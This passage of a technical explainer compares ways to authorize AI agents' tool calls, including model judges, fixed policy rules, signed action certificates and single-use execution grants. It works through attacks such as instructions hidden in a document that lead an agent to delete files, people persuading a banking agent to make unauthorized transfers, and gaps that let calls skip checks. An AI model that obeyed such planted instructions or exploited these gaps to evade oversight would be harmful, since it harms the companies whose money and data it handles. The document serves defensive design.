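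These expressions check the call's arguments. They could cap a payment at 1,000 dollars or reject accounts outside a fixed list, but NVIDIA describes no way for them to look up a supplier's current record. The remaining per-tool check uses a language model to judge whether the call is safe. Unlike an output rail, that model receives the actual recipient and attachment, but its verdict can still be wrong.

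## Google's model judge and the Open Agent Passport: two checks on the structured call

Google offers a model-based check on tool calls as a managed service. Its semantic governance policies are rules in plain English, and a language model compares each proposed call with those rules and the user's request. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced the public preview on 29 June 2026. The Open Agent Passport, the signed credential from APort Technologies, also comes with a check that runs before the call, but it uses ordinary code to compare the call with fixed limits. Both systems receive the tool's name and arguments, so unlike the text-only rail, they can distinguish 500 dollars to A-118 from 5,000 dollars to B-902.

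### How Google's judge reaches a verdict

The check works through Agent Gateway, a Google proxy that sits between the agent and both its model and its tools. When the model proposes a call, the gateway uses the agent's identity to find the policies that apply. It then sends the policies, the call and the conversation to a policy engine, which Google Cloud calls the policy decision point.

The engine's judging model also receives the list of available tools. It checks whether the call matches the user's request and complies with the company's rules. If the call passes both checks, the model response containing it goes to the agent unchanged. Otherwise, the engine replaces the call with a denial message that gives a reason, so the agent can explain the refusal to the user. The check on user intent is on by default, but administrators can turn it off.

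Google keeps the rules in natural language instead of translating them into a policy language. In one of its examples, an administrator writes that a refund tool may accept only amounts of $80 or less, and the judge interprets that sentence at every call. A company can therefore change a rule without changing any code, but the wording affects the result. Google Cloud advises administrators to state exact limits, because a model handles "$50" better than "reasonable". It also advises them to use the tool's own terms, because "give money back" is a poor match for a parameter called `refund_amount`. The engine cuts off each tool's description after 750 characters, so a condition at the end of a long description may never reach the judge.

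### Three calls by a finance agent

Google's example is a finance team's agent that can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. According to Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call*, the company's one policy is that before the earnings release, unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses at example.com, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester’s seniority".

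The judge allows an email to the company's controller but, under the policy, denies one to an outside investor that is copied to a personal Gmail address. A fixed rule could catch the second email by its addresses, but unless it could also detect unreleased results, it would have to block all outside mail, including a lunch invitation to the same investor. The judge can often infer from the conversation what the agent is sending.

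The last of the three calls would delete the drafts in a folder called Forecasts, following instructions concealed in a planning document that the agent opened. The judge denies the call because the user didn't ask for the deletion and no policy allows deletions. This case is harder for a fixed rule, because the same call with the same arguments would have been fine if the user had asked the agent to clear out the folder. A rule that receives only the call must allow both deletions or forbid both.

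These are illustrations, and Google's guides to the feature give no error rates for the judge. Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, warns that verdicts "may vary" because they come from a probabilistic model. She recommends reviewing them in dry run mode, where the engine logs verdicts but blocks nothing, before enforcing them. A company can then find the mistakes and reword its rules. Anyone who audits the logs later needs to know which mode was on, because a call marked DENY during a dry run still went ahead.

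The variation matters most when an agent can propose the same call again. Suppose a judge wrongly allows a forbidden payment 1 percent of the time, and each verdict is independent. Over 100 attempts, the chance of at least one ALLOW is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The 1 percent is invented, and real verdicts on the same payment would probably not be fully independent. A fixed rule avoids this problem because it gives the same answer to the same call every time.

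### What the judge takes on trust

According to Sehrawat, the judge bases its decision on the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies. The finance policy depends on when the company publishes its results, so she advises putting the earnings date in the agent's instructions. If the company postpones the release and nobody updates the instructions, the judge will use the wrong date.

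Relying on the conversation is riskier when the rule requires somebody's approval. In another of Google's examples, an agent may not start a marketing campaign without explicit approval from a manager. The engine checks only tool calls, so it doesn't interfere while the user plans a campaign with the agent. When the user says to start it, the model proposes a campaign with a budget of 50,000, and the judge denies the call because the conversation contains no approval.

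In the second version, the user writes that a named vice president has reviewed the plan and approved the budget. The model proposes the campaign again, this time with the vice president's email address in an `approval` argument, and the judge allows it. Google presents this as a compliant call. But the only evidence of the approval is the user's claim in the chat, which the `approval` argument repeats. The judge's decision therefore depends on that claim, even though the judge has the complete call.

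A company could avoid this by having the campaign tool look up the approval in a system where only managers can record one. Google tells customers to keep their other access controls, including approval limits based on an employee's role. But anyone who copies the example unchanged will have a rule that a user can satisfy by typing a sentence.

For invoice 4471, a company might write the policy "Pay suppliers only to the account in their record". If the agent has already looked up the supplier and the result is in the conversation, the judge can compare the recorded account, A-118, with B-902. Otherwise, the judge has only "as agreed" and any account number in the invoice, which may be the source of the fraud. Writing A-118 into the policy would fix that, but the judge would then only be comparing two strings, which ordinary code does more reliably.

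### When Google's engine gives no verdict

The engine does not evaluate streamed responses. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* tells developers to have their agents call the model without streaming. According to its troubleshooting table, a streamed call returns "no verdict or an error". An error would normally stop the agent, but a missing verdict might mean that the call went through unchecked, so a company should not record a missing verdict as an ALLOW.

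Google's sample configuration contains the line `failOpen: false`. In gateways of this kind, that setting normally stops traffic if the gateway can't get an answer from the engine. But the gateway sends requests to the engine only if their web addresses match a condition in the configuration, so the setting has no effect on other requests. The supported interfaces include OpenAI's Chat Completions but not its newer Responses API. A developer who switches an agent to the Responses API could therefore lose the check without changing any policy, much as a typing error can switch off NeMo Guardrails's tool checks.

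### The Passport's fixed rules

The Open Agent Passport uses a hook, a point at which the agent's framework pauses to run other code. When the framework is about to run a tool, the hook passes the call to APort's policy engine and waits for the answer. The engine then goes through these steps:

1. It denies the call if the passport is not active, for example because it has been suspended.
2. It denies the call if the passport doesn't list the capability that the call needs, such as `payments.charge`.
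3. It looks up the policy pack, a set of rules for that capability, and denies the call if there isn't one.
4. It denies the call if the passport's assurance level is too low. The levels range from an unverified self-description to checks of government ID and bank statements.
5. It compares the call's arguments with the passport's limits and denies the call if any rule is broken.
6. It returns ESCALATE if the passport requires a person's approval, and otherwise ALLOW.

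The rules can only compare values and check whether something is on a list. They can't call a model or look anything up, so the same call, passport and policy pack always produce the same decision. This makes the rules easy to test in advance. Uchibeke acknowledges that the reference software does not yet implement ESCALATE, so developers who want human approval have to build it into their own applications.

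Fixed rules can also depend on claims that nobody has checked. One of the published policy packs, for refunds, requires an amount, a currency and a reason code. It denies the refund if the amount is above the limit or if the currency or reason code isn't on the accepted list. The model supplies the reason code as one of the call's arguments. If it enters an accepted code for a customer who has no valid complaint, the code still passes, because the rule checks only that it is on the list.

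For the invoice, the Passport needs a list of permitted recipients as well as a maximum amount. If A-118 is on the list and B-902 isn't, the Passport will always deny a payment to B-902, regardless of what the agent writes or the invoice contains. Someone at the company has to keep the list correct, because any account a fraudster manages to add will also pass the recipient check.

Whether the passport can enforce limits over time is less clear. Uchibeke's example passport has a daily cap of 25,000 dollars, which requires a running total. Yet the paper says that rules use no external state and that the engine evaluates each call independently. It leaves running totals for detecting split payments to the next version. A company should test the daily cap before relying on it.

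### The signed record and the failure rules

Every decision produces a log entry with the agent, the tool, the arguments, the decision and the time. Each entry carries a digital signature, and each agent's entries form a hash chain. Because each entry in the chain depends on the one before it, editing or removing an entry leaves a detectable break. An auditor can use the log to verify what the engine decided, but not whether the tool ran afterwards or ran with the same arguments.

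Over 1,000 requests, APort measured a median delay of 53 milliseconds, including about 10 for the signature. This counts processing time on APort's servers but not network travel time. Running the check locally took longer, a median of 174 milliseconds, which Uchibeke attributes to the time it takes to start a Python process. The service writes the log entry after it returns the decision. This saves about 9 milliseconds, but a crash between the two steps could leave a payment without a stored entry.

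If the authorization service is unavailable, the default is to deny the call. Operators can choose to let calls through during an outage, an option meant for development and migration, and the log records that they did. The engine denies calls with missing fields or arguments of the wrong type. When an issuer suspends a passport, the suspension can take up to 30 seconds to spread, so an agent could still make calls in that time.

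None of these rules help if the framework never calls the hook. Uchibeke acknowledges that the design assumes a trustworthy framework, and that anyone who controls the framework can bypass the check. Coverage may also differ between frameworks. For Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, the paper lists a hook named `beforeShellExecution`, which suggests that the check covers shell commands but perhaps not the editor's other tools.

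### The Vault test

APort tested the Passport with a public contest called Vault, in which participants tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. The contest had five tiers and, by March 2026, had produced 4,437 authorization decisions in 1,151 sessions. Tier 1 had a permissive policy, with high limits and no restrictions on recipients, and 588 of 788 attempts (74.6 percent) succeeded. Tier 5 had a restrictive policy and a $5,000 prize, and none of the 879 attempts succeeded.

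The 74.6 percent figure mainly reflects the model's behavior, because the Passport's engine allowed the call in 581 of its 586 decisions at Tier 1. Most of the failed attempts failed because the model declined to propose a transfer. The result is decent evidence that people can often persuade this model to misuse a payment tool.

The meaning of the zero at Tier 5 depends on what the policy allowed, and Uchibeke describes the policy in two ways. In the results section, the passport has "zero capabilities, $0 limit", so no transfer could pass. In the discussion of the test's limitations, however, the policy permitted transfers to approved recipients within set amounts.

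The published totals don't fully match either description. The engine denied all 1,911 calls it received at Tier 5, including 150 that were malformed. Across all five tiers, it denied 1,453 calls because the passport lacked the necessary capability, so at least 308 well-formed Tier 5 calls must have been denied for some other reason. If the passport's capability list had been empty, almost every well-formed call should have failed at the capability step. But the totals also imply that at least 968 of the Tier 5 denials, just over half, were for a missing capability. The policy may have changed during the contest. Uchibeke promises to release the data, which should settle the question.

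In either case, persuasion couldn't have changed the engine's decision, because no model takes part in it. The contest tested whether the hook ran every time and whether the code applied the rules correctly. Nobody got past them with $5,000 on offer, which is some evidence that both worked. But only technical attacks on the protocol could reveal a flaw in the hook or the code, and Uchibeke notes that the participants leaned towards social engineering instead.

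Uchibeke also let participants choose which tiers to attempt instead of assigning them at random. The model and interface were the same at both tiers, and he calls the two groups comparable, but Tier 5 attracted more persistent attackers. A different group of participants might have raised or lowered the 74.6 percent result, but would hardly have affected the zero percent result, since a fixed rule that forbids a transfer forbids it to everyone.

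A bigger gap is that the contest did not measure useful work. A policy that blocked every transfer would also have scored 0 out of 879. Uchibeke doesn't report how many legitimate payments the policy let through, which one would need to know to evaluate it as a product. He discloses in the paper that he founded APort, which built the system and ran the contest. The paper cites no independent replication.

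In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) tested a policy modelled on the Passport and his own rival gateway against nine incidents from a published red-team exercise with working agents. His gateway blocked all nine, and the Passport-style policy blocked four. He attributes the gap to the Passport identifying the agent without verifying which person sent each message. His gateway requires a signature on every user message and applies the sender's permissions. The score deserves caution because Kodathala designed one of the two systems and tested only an imitation of the other, but the missing identity check is a real difference in design.

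He also reports results on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. His gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient, an error that couldn't have shown up in the Vault contest. Fixed rules tend to cause this kind of mistake because neither a new supplier nor a fraudster is on the list of known accounts.

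### Where each kind of check fits

Google uses both kinds of check. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a sample customer support agent that Google released as open source. In the demonstration, a customer with a $149 order demands a $10,000 refund. A gateway outside the model applies fixed transaction limits and can block the refund. Google calls it a "Semantic Gateway", which is easy to confuse with the semantic governance policies, but its checks are deterministic.

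AgentCore Policy, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, is a compromise. Developers can write rules as natural-language prompts or in Cedar, a formal policy language, and the gateway enforces them deterministically. If a model helps draft a rule, a person can read and test the result before it applies to any call. Deterministic enforcement removes the variation between verdicts but loses the judge's ability to consider what the user wanted in a particular conversation.

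For payments, it makes sense to check amounts, recipients and currencies with fixed rules and to use a judge for questions of purpose, such as whether anyone asked for the payment. If the executor requires both checks to pass, then even when an invoice misleads the judge, the payment can't exceed the limit or go to an unlisted account. Requiring both also causes more false alarms, since either check can wrongly block a legitimate payment. A company could roughly estimate how many to expect with a dry run.

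Even if both checks judge the call correctly, the agent could still pay invoice 4471 twice. After an ALLOW, Google's engine passes the response to the agent unchanged, and Google doesn't describe any proof of approval that the bank could verify and mark as used. The Passport does sign its decision, but for the audit log. Its fixed rules are designed to give identical calls identical answers, so if the agent submits the same 500 payment again, they produce another ALLOW. To prevent the second payment, the executor would need a grant that it can redeem only once.

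## Action certificates: Proof-Carrying Agent Actions and intent certificates

An action certificate is a verifiable record of a decision about one exact action. It is meant to give the executor proof of approval, which Google's engine and the Open Agent Passport don't provide. For invoice 4471, the certificate could list the approver, the policy version, the amount, the account and an expiry time.

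A valid certificate proves that a particular issuer approved a particular call. It doesn't prove that the issuer was right to approve it.

### Binding a decision to one call

An action digest, which is a hash of the call, usually links the decision to the call. The same JSON call can be written as many different byte sequences, because spaces and field order don't affect its meaning, but different byte sequences produce different hashes. The issuer and the executor therefore need to agree on one canonical form before hashing.

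The usual rules come from Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*. Software removes the whitespace between elements, sorts the field names in every object, keeps lists in their original order, writes each number in one fixed way (4.50 becomes 4.5) and encodes the result as UTF-8. It must not accept an object that contains the same field name twice. In this form, the permitted payment is:

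```json
{"arguments":{"account":"A-118","amount":500,"invoice":"4471"},"name":"pay_invoice"}
```

A few lines of Python can hash it with SHA-256, a standard hash function, and compare it with two other calls:

```python
import hashlib, json

def digest(call):
    text = json.dumps(call, sort_keys=True, separators=(",", ":"),
                      ensure_ascii=False)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()

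approved  = {"name": "pay_invoice", "arguments":
             {"invoice": "4471", "amount": 500, "account": "A-118"}}
reordered = {"arguments": {"account": "A-118", "amount": 500,
             "invoice": "4471"}, "name": "pay_invoice"}
changed   = {"name": "pay_invoice", "arguments":
             {"invoice": "4471", "amount": 5000, "account": "A-118"}}

digest(approved) == digest(reordered)   # True
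digest(approved) == digest(changed)     # False
```

Each digest is 64 hexadecimal characters long. Reordering the fields doesn't change the digest, but adding a zero to the amount changes it completely. Before running a call, the executor computes the call's digest and rejects the call if it doesn't match the one in the certificate. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second call with the same SHA-256 digest.

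This Python shortcut matches JCS for the invoice payment, but not for every call. If a program stores the amount as 500.0, Python keeps the ".0" and JCS drops it. Two programs would then compute different digests for the same payment, even though neither had tampered with it, and the payment would be delayed. *The Canonical Action Identifier (CAID)* (Schrock, 2026) avoids this by writing amounts of money as text. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards and has not endorsed it. Under its rules, "1.50" and "1.5" still have different digests, so the issuer has to choose one spelling before hashing. A widely used time standard also allows several spellings of the same instant, so a draft on action references at the IETF (2026) requires a single time format.

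A digest also protects only the fields that go into it. Schrock's example is a digest of `{"action": "wire"}`, which looks like a commitment to a bank transfer but covers no amount, currency or recipient. His sample payment type requires all three, plus an identifier for the payment instruction. If any of these is missing, the software does not produce an identifier for the action.

The invoice call would fail that test because it has no currency field, so its digest would be the same whether the bank paid 500 dollars or 500 euros. The call also doesn't identify the company that is paying. *Faramesh* (2026), a separate design for controlling agents' actions, includes the party the agent acts for and the system it acts on, and leaves out the model's prompts and reasoning.

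A digest also doesn't identify the approver, since anyone can compute one. *The NOA Action Digest* (Toraman, 2026) describes a test with a forged approval record and a forged execution grant whose signature was 64 zero bytes. The digest calculation accepted both documents because it doesn't check signatures, and only the separate signature check caught the forgery.

### What a Proof-Carrying certificate contains

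Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, proposes a certificate for companies whose agents run on several vendors' software. Publishing a file might be a shell command in one system and a tool call in another, and the certificate is supposed to describe both in the same terms. For a raw action *a*, Wang defines it as:

C(a) = (E(a), Q_r(a), Q_h(a), P(a), I(a))

E is the action envelope, a standard description of the action. It identifies the agent, its goal, the systems and data it may use, who requested the action and who owns the policy. It also records where the effects go, including whether the destination is public and whether the agent used a company account or a personal one. An upload to an employee's personal storage can therefore get a different decision than the same upload to company storage.

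Q_r contains runtime receipts, which are records from the software that runs the agent. They can cover four stages: before the input, before the tool call, after the tool call and before the output. Q_h contains approval receipts, which record who approved the action, what they decided, when and through which system. Wang's description doesn't require the approver's own signature, which some IETF drafts add.

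P, the replay and proof state, includes a summary, the evidence and a digest of the whole bundle. An auditor can use it to recompute the decision and check for missing evidence, a changed policy, a mismatched digest or a materially different risk result. I holds integrity data, such as cryptographic commitments and attestations from other systems.

The name "Proof-Carrying Agent Actions" comes from proof-carrying code, a technique from the 1990s in which a program comes with a proof that a computer can check. Wang's certificate is a record of the action rather than a mathematical proof. The software checks the proposed action, opens the record, stores the agent's assumptions, waits for approval if the policy requires it, and adds the outcome. A blocked payment also ends with a record, called a non-execution proof, so an auditor can find out why it was blocked.

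The complete certificate therefore exists only after the action has run or failed to run, so an executor deciding whether to pay would have only the earlier parts. Wang leaves tool execution to the agent's own software and doesn't describe a step in which an executor compares a digest with the call it received. The envelope's minimum fields also don't include the call's arguments. A company that used this certificate for payments would have to add the amount and account, and write its own code for the executor to verify the call.

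### When the integration only observes

The envelope states which kind of system ran the agent and how the governance software connects to it. Wang calls the connection the adapter mode and rates each mode by how well it can intercept an action. Code inside the agent's software and hooks that run just before a tool are "strong". Gateways and adapters that forward session events are "moderate". A bridge to a vendor's managed platform is "selective", because the vendor still controls part of the execution. An observer, which receives the results afterwards, is "weak".

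Another field records whether an approval could have stopped the action. `pre_execution_gate` means the governance software or an attached control can pause the action before it has any effect. `delegated_runtime_control` means another system enforced the decision, and `runtime_controlled` means the action completed without a firm review step beforehand. `observe_only` means the evidence arrived after execution or after the agent gave up.

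Suppose the governance software finds the 5,000 payment in a log the next morning. It can still produce a certificate with the account, the time and the name of the person who requested the payment. That would help an investigation, but the money is already gone, and the certificate should not count as permission. If the certificate recorded only that a review took place, an auditor could easily assume that the review came before the payment.

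### Wang's evaluation

Wang tested how well the system decided whether to allow an action, simulate it first, ask for approval or block it. Wang replayed the benchmark's 24 scenarios across four kinds of runtime, producing 96 cases. The system made the expected choice in all 96. Static rules did so in 58.3 percent of cases, and a method based on a single score in 37.5 percent.

Removing parts of the certificate gave more informative results, which are decent evidence that the parts serve different purposes. Without the data on where an action's effects go, the system got 12 of the 96 cases wrong, and without the enforceability field it got eight wrong. Removing the integrity data didn't affect the choices, but it made the bundle digests unstable.

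The perfect score is much weaker evidence. The benchmark belongs to the same project as the software, so the score mostly shows that the code follows the rules its developer had in mind. The 96 cases are also repetitions of only 24 scenarios. Wang withholds the scenarios, thresholds and weights, so outsiders can't repeat the test. He also warns readers not to treat the result as proof that the problem is solved.

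The score also measures decisions, not enforcement. One of the four runtimes was an observer, so if each scenario ran once on each runtime, as the totals suggest, 24 of the correct choices came from a system that couldn't have acted on them in time. Runtime receipts were on average only 51.6 percent complete, which Wang attributes to including such weak connections.

### From a user's request to an intent certificate

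A certificate can also be based on the user's request. In *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) propose an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what one request justifies. It addresses the problem that an agent's credentials are usually broader than any one request. A company may let an agent read, export and delete records, but a request for a summary doesn't justify exporting or deleting them. Zhu and Wang built the certificate on OpenPort, a gateway between agents and a company's data.

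The gateway derives the certificate only from the authenticated user's own message and trusted data about it, so instructions in an attachment, web page or tool result are not a valid source. A classifier, which may be a set of rules or a language model, determines from the message which kinds of action are allowed and forbidden, with limits on the records and effects. The certificate ties these permissions and limits to the user, the session, the policy version and a hash of the request. In one example, a certificate for summarizing a week of records allows reading and summarizing, forbids creating, updating, deleting and exporting, and expires after five minutes.

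Before the model picks a tool, the gateway lists the tools that the agent's ordinary permissions allow and removes any that the certificate doesn't cover. The gateway can only shorten the list, so a bad certificate can't give the agent new powers. Without a valid certificate, the model gets only the tools it needs to ask the user for clarification.

The model can still put the wrong values into a permitted tool, or call a hidden tool by name. The gateway therefore checks each proposed call:

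1. It applies the ordinary permissions to the tool and its arguments.
2. It denies the call with the code `agent.intent_invalid` if the certificate is missing, invalid or expired.
3. It estimates the call's effect, using the tool's description or a trial calculation.
4. It denies the call with `agent.intent_tool_mismatch` if the kind of action, the records or the estimated effect fall outside the certificate.
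5. It combines the certificate's review setting with its own risk rules and applies the more cautious result. The call may run, become a draft or wait for confirmation.

The application can ask for a new certificate after `agent.intent_invalid`, but resending the same call after a mismatch is pointless. Zhu and Wang also propose a longer list of codes that distinguishes, for example, an expired certificate from an argument that exceeds its limit. In its "off" and "legacy" modes, the gateway skips steps 2 to 4 and falls back on ordinary permissions.

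If the finance manager writes "Pay 500 dollars to A-118 for invoice 4471", the certificate can contain both the amount and the account, and the gateway will deny the 5,000 payment. If she writes "Pay invoice 4471 as agreed", the classifier has neither. It can prompt her for them or produce a certificate that allows a payment without a useful limit. Unlike Google's judge, which interprets the conversation at every call, the classifier interprets the request once, and fixed code then compares each call with the certificate. An error in that interpretation can affect every call until the certificate expires.

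An intent certificate also covers a range of actions, so it is not strictly an action certificate. Two payments of 500 dollars to A-118 would both fit the manager's request. Zhu and Wang propose ending a certificate once its effect is complete, but the prototype does not do this yet.

### What happened when models wrote the certificates

In the main test, three open-weight models wrote the certificates and proposed the calls for 34 tasks, three times each. Of the 306 trials, 198 involved an attack or an ambiguous request. In those, the gateway accepted 40 unsafe drafts but completed no unsafe actions. The other 108 trials were ordinary requests, and the gateway completed none of them. A third of these trials ended with a draft for someone to review, and most of the rest failed because the model's call was malformed.

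The result of zero unsafe actions is therefore weak evidence, for much the same reason as the zero in APort's Vault contest. A system that finishes no ordinary tasks has little opportunity to finish a harmful one. Zhu and Wang also did not run the same models on OpenPort without certificates, so, as they acknowledge, the certificates' effect is unknown.

The 40 unsafe drafts show where the method fails. In 24 of them, an attack raised an amount above what the user had asked for. Fifteen of those certificates contained no enforceable limits, and the other nine had limits too weak to catch the change. In a separate test, the models correctly identified the kind of action, such as creating a record, in 73 to 85 percent of cases. They got the resource limits that the gateway needed right in only 18 to 58 percent.

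When Zhu and Wang wrote correct certificates themselves, the gateway hid every unjustified high-risk tool and accepted no unsafe drafts in 74 attack or ambiguous tasks. So the fixed checks worked on their examples, and the weak point was the certificate. They also rescored the models' logs with stricter handling of limits, which removed all 40 unsafe drafts but reduced the useful drafts from 36 to 15. They wrote those stricter rules after looking at the failures, so results on new tasks could be worse.

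### A classifier's verdict beside a certificate

| | Classifier's verdict | Action certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Input seen | The content sent to the classifier, sometimes only message text | The exact call, with the policy and records needed to decide |
| Issuer | Whoever runs the classifier | A party with authority to approve this kind of action |
| Object bound | None, unless other software adds a link | One action, through its digest |
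| Lifetime | Usually unstated | Until a stated expiry time, or until the executor uses it |
| How another party verifies it | Runs the classifier again or trusts its log | Checks the signature, issuer and expiry, and recomputes the digest |
| Typical error | Allows harmful content or blocks harmless content | Correctly identifies an action that the issuer should not have approved |

Some "certificates" lack the properties in the right-hand column. In *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), an agent's certificate contains a hash of the agent's tools and their versions, and any change to these invalidates the certificate. This would expose a replaced payment tool, but it couldn't be used to distinguish the two payments for invoice 4471, because both use the same tool.

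### A certificate from a text filter

Suppose a company keeps the text-only rail from the invoice example and adds a signing service. When the rail allows the agent's message, the service hashes the tool call that came with it and signs the digest. The resulting certificate identifies the exact call and has an expiry time and a valid signature. An executor that checked only those things would accept it.

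But the rail still can't distinguish the two payments, so the service would sign either one. The digest stops anyone from changing the call after the signature, which is an improvement over a bare "allow". However, the certificate is only as reliable as the text filter for deciding whether the payment should happen.

Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi (2026), in *No Certificate, No Execution*, set out the condition that this service fails. They consider a trace τ, which is a proposed sequence of steps together with its evidence. The executor runs τ only if it belongs to the set of certified traces, L_cert. If every certified trace also belongs to L_Π, the set that the policy Π permits, then everything the executor runs is permitted:

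Execute(τ) ⇒ τ ∈ L_cert ⊆ L_Π

The proof is valid, but the main difficulty is making the second part true. The paper calls that assumption sound certification, and it distinguishes a certificate from a confidence score or an agent's own approval. A filter that certifies both invoice payments is unsound because the policy forbids one of them.

They also warn of "certificate laundering", in which a weak certifier approves a high-risk action outside its authority. An executor can prevent this by keeping a list of which issuers may approve which actions. The text filter's key could be on the list for publishing messages but not for bank transfers.

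### When a valid certificate covers a bad action

A sound certifier can still approve a payment that the company will regret. If the policy requires only the right amount and the agreed account, the certificate for invoice 4471 is valid even if the supplier never delivered the goods. An intent certificate can likewise accurately reflect a foolish request. Schrock says explicitly that his identifiers do not assert that an action was "authorized, executed, safe, or wise".

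Policies that check each call separately can also fail to limit the total. Liu Yanglet and colleagues give the example of a protected database with a limit of five queries, where each of six queries may be acceptable by itself but together they break the limit. Similarly, a certifier that keeps no record of earlier payments would approve ten payments of 500 dollars each, for a total of 5,000 dollars.

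## EBL-Core: execution grants that can be used once

Anyone can copy a signed certificate. If an agent sends the executor the certificate for invoice 4471 twice, both copies have a valid signature, the right amount and the right account. The executor can reject the second copy only if it has a record of the first.

Wu and colleagues at the Chinese company Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology published EBL-Core, a specification built around such a record, in September 2026. The specification sets conditions for running one exact action, once, at the execution boundary, the last point where software can stop an action before it affects the outside world. Other companies could implement the specification in their products, and Wu and colleagues supply a small test version.

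### What goes into a decision

The specification begins with a function that decides on one proposed action:

Γ_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) → (d, r, π)

Γ is the adjudication function, and the adjudicator is the program that computes it. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company treasury's request to send up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency pegged to the US dollar, to a pre-approved recipient. The agent turns this request into a transfer of 7,500 USDC.

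| Symbol | Meaning | In the treasury example |
|---|---|---|
| K | Root policy, whose limits the operational policy can't relax | At most 10,000 USDC, from an enabled and funded account |
| P | Operational policy, which can only add restrictions | At most 9,000 USDC |
| I | Intent, a structured version of the request | Up to 10,000 USDC to `beneficiary-alice` within a set period |
| x | Candidate, the exact action proposed | 7,500 USDC to `beneficiary-alice`, with a fee of at most 25 |
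| Ev | Evidence | An allowlist entry, a ledger snapshot and an approval record |
| Ctx | Context, other facts that affect the decision | Account enabled, balance 10,000, ledger version 42 |
| t | Time of the decision | A timestamp |
| d | Decision | ALLOW |
| r | Reason code | OK |
| π | Derivation, a checkable record of how the decision follows from the inputs | Three evidence requirements, all met |

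The candidate must settle every choice that the intent leaves open. An agent can't get approval for "a transfer of up to 9,000" and pick the amount afterwards. If it changes the recipient, amount, network or fee, the result is a different candidate with a different digest, and the adjudicator has to decide again.

The same inputs must always produce the same decision and reason, so the adjudicator can't check a clock, query a network service or call a model while it decides. Other software has to collect any information it needs from these sources first and put it in the inputs. These could include a verdict from a model such as Google's judge, as evidence, if a policy required it.

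### Why incomplete evidence leads to a denial

Each policy generates a set of evidence obligations, which are facts that somebody must document before the action runs. Wu and colleagues call the root policy's set Q_K and the operational policy's set Q_P. For the treasury transfer, the root policy requires evidence that the recipient is on the allowlist and that the account holds enough money. The operational policy requires approval from enough people.

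The adjudicator gives each obligation one of five statuses: VALID, UNKNOWN, MISSING, EXPIRED or CONFLICT. It returns ALLOW only if the inputs are well formed, the candidate fits the intent, both policies permit it, and

Status(q, Ev, Ctx, t) = VALID for every q in Q_K ∪ Q_P

If any obligation has another status, the condition is false and the decision is DENY. For example, an expired approval results in DENY even if the balance is sufficient.

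The rule matters because an attacker may influence which records reach the adjudicator. If missing evidence counted as neutral, they could get a payment through by withholding the record that would have blocked it. Similarly, if two sources report different balances, software that picks one may pick the wrong one, so an obligation can't be VALID while an applicable conflict remains unresolved.

An operator can use the status to decide whether to renew an approval, find a record or settle a disagreement. Supplying the new evidence creates a new set of inputs, and the adjudicator starts again from those rather than reviving the old decision.

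When several checks fail at once, EBL-Core takes the reason code from the first failure in a fixed order. Malformed input comes first, followed by mismatches with the intent, root policy, root evidence, operational policy and operational evidence, in that order. Two correct implementations should therefore give the same reason for the same denial.

### The contract, the grant and redemption

Adjudication changes nothing outside the adjudicator. EBL-Core needs three more operations before money can move.

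The first creates an Execution Release Contract, which records the decision (approval or denial), digests of the inputs and the derivation, and a period of validity. Despite its name, the contract carries no authority. A thief who copied the contract for an approved transfer would have proof that the transfer met the conditions, but couldn't use it to make the transfer.

Next, an issuer verifies the contract and, if the decision was ALLOW, creates an Execution Grant. The grant carries authority only for the exact candidate in the contract.

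The last operation is redemption, in which the executor exchanges the grant for one execution. It first checks that the grant is unused and that the candidate matches. The current time must fall within the validity period, and both policy versions, the evidence and the context must be unchanged. Every policy condition and evidence obligation must still hold.

These steps are separate because a decision can go out of date before the payment runs. The separation also lets an auditor examine the contract without holding anything that could move money.

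The redemption rules are strict and can be inconvenient. A new version of either policy invalidates every unused grant issued under the old one, even if the new version would allow the same payments. In the treasury example, the context includes the account's balance and the ledger version, so any other payment from the account would also invalidate the grant. If the account is busy, a transfer might need repeated decisions even though nobody objects to it.

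Most of these parts are old, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. Dennis and Van Horn described capability systems in 1966. These systems represent a permission as a protected reference to an object and the operations its holder may perform on it. Macaroons, from 2014, are credentials with conditions attached. Bauer, Schneider and Felten described a proof-carrying authorization system in 2001, in which the requester supplies a logical proof that the policies permit the request and a trusted verifier checks it. EBL-Core's derivation follows the same idea.

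Wu and colleagues claim only that EBL-Core's combination of features is new. They compared it with six earlier designs, including Proof-Carrying Agent Actions and intent certificates, and found that none has all six of EBL-Core's main features built in. Since they took those features from their own design, the comparison shows how EBL-Core differs from the others. They don't claim it shows that EBL-Core is more secure.

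### Why a message can't enforce its own single use

If the executor looks only at the message, it can't distinguish a grant from an exact copy of it, so it must accept both or reject both. The same argument, applied to two payments instead of two uses of one message, showed why the text-only rail fails.

To keep a copied grant from being reused, every executor that might accept it has to use the same stored record of whether it has been spent. If two executors keep separate records, the same grant will work once at each. Adding a nonce, a value that distinguishes one grant from another, isn't enough because the copy contains the same nonce. An expiry time limits how long a copy works but not how often.

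In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the form of the credential matters. Their CapLease system gives the executor an authenticated document containing the authorization details, while a second system gives it only a reference to details stored on a server. Both used the same stored records and update rules, and both blocked every replay in the tests. Xu and colleagues conclude that the protection comes from the stored records, which fits the argument about copies.

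In EBL-Core, the record for each grant holds one of four states. A new grant is ISSUED. It becomes CONSUMED when it is successfully redeemed, EXPIRED when its validity period ends, or REVOKED when it is withdrawn. These last three states are final, so a company that revokes a grant by mistake has to issue a new one.

### Two requests at the same moment

Storing the state isn't enough if the executor checks it and updates it in separate steps. Suppose two copies of the grant for the 500 payment arrive together:

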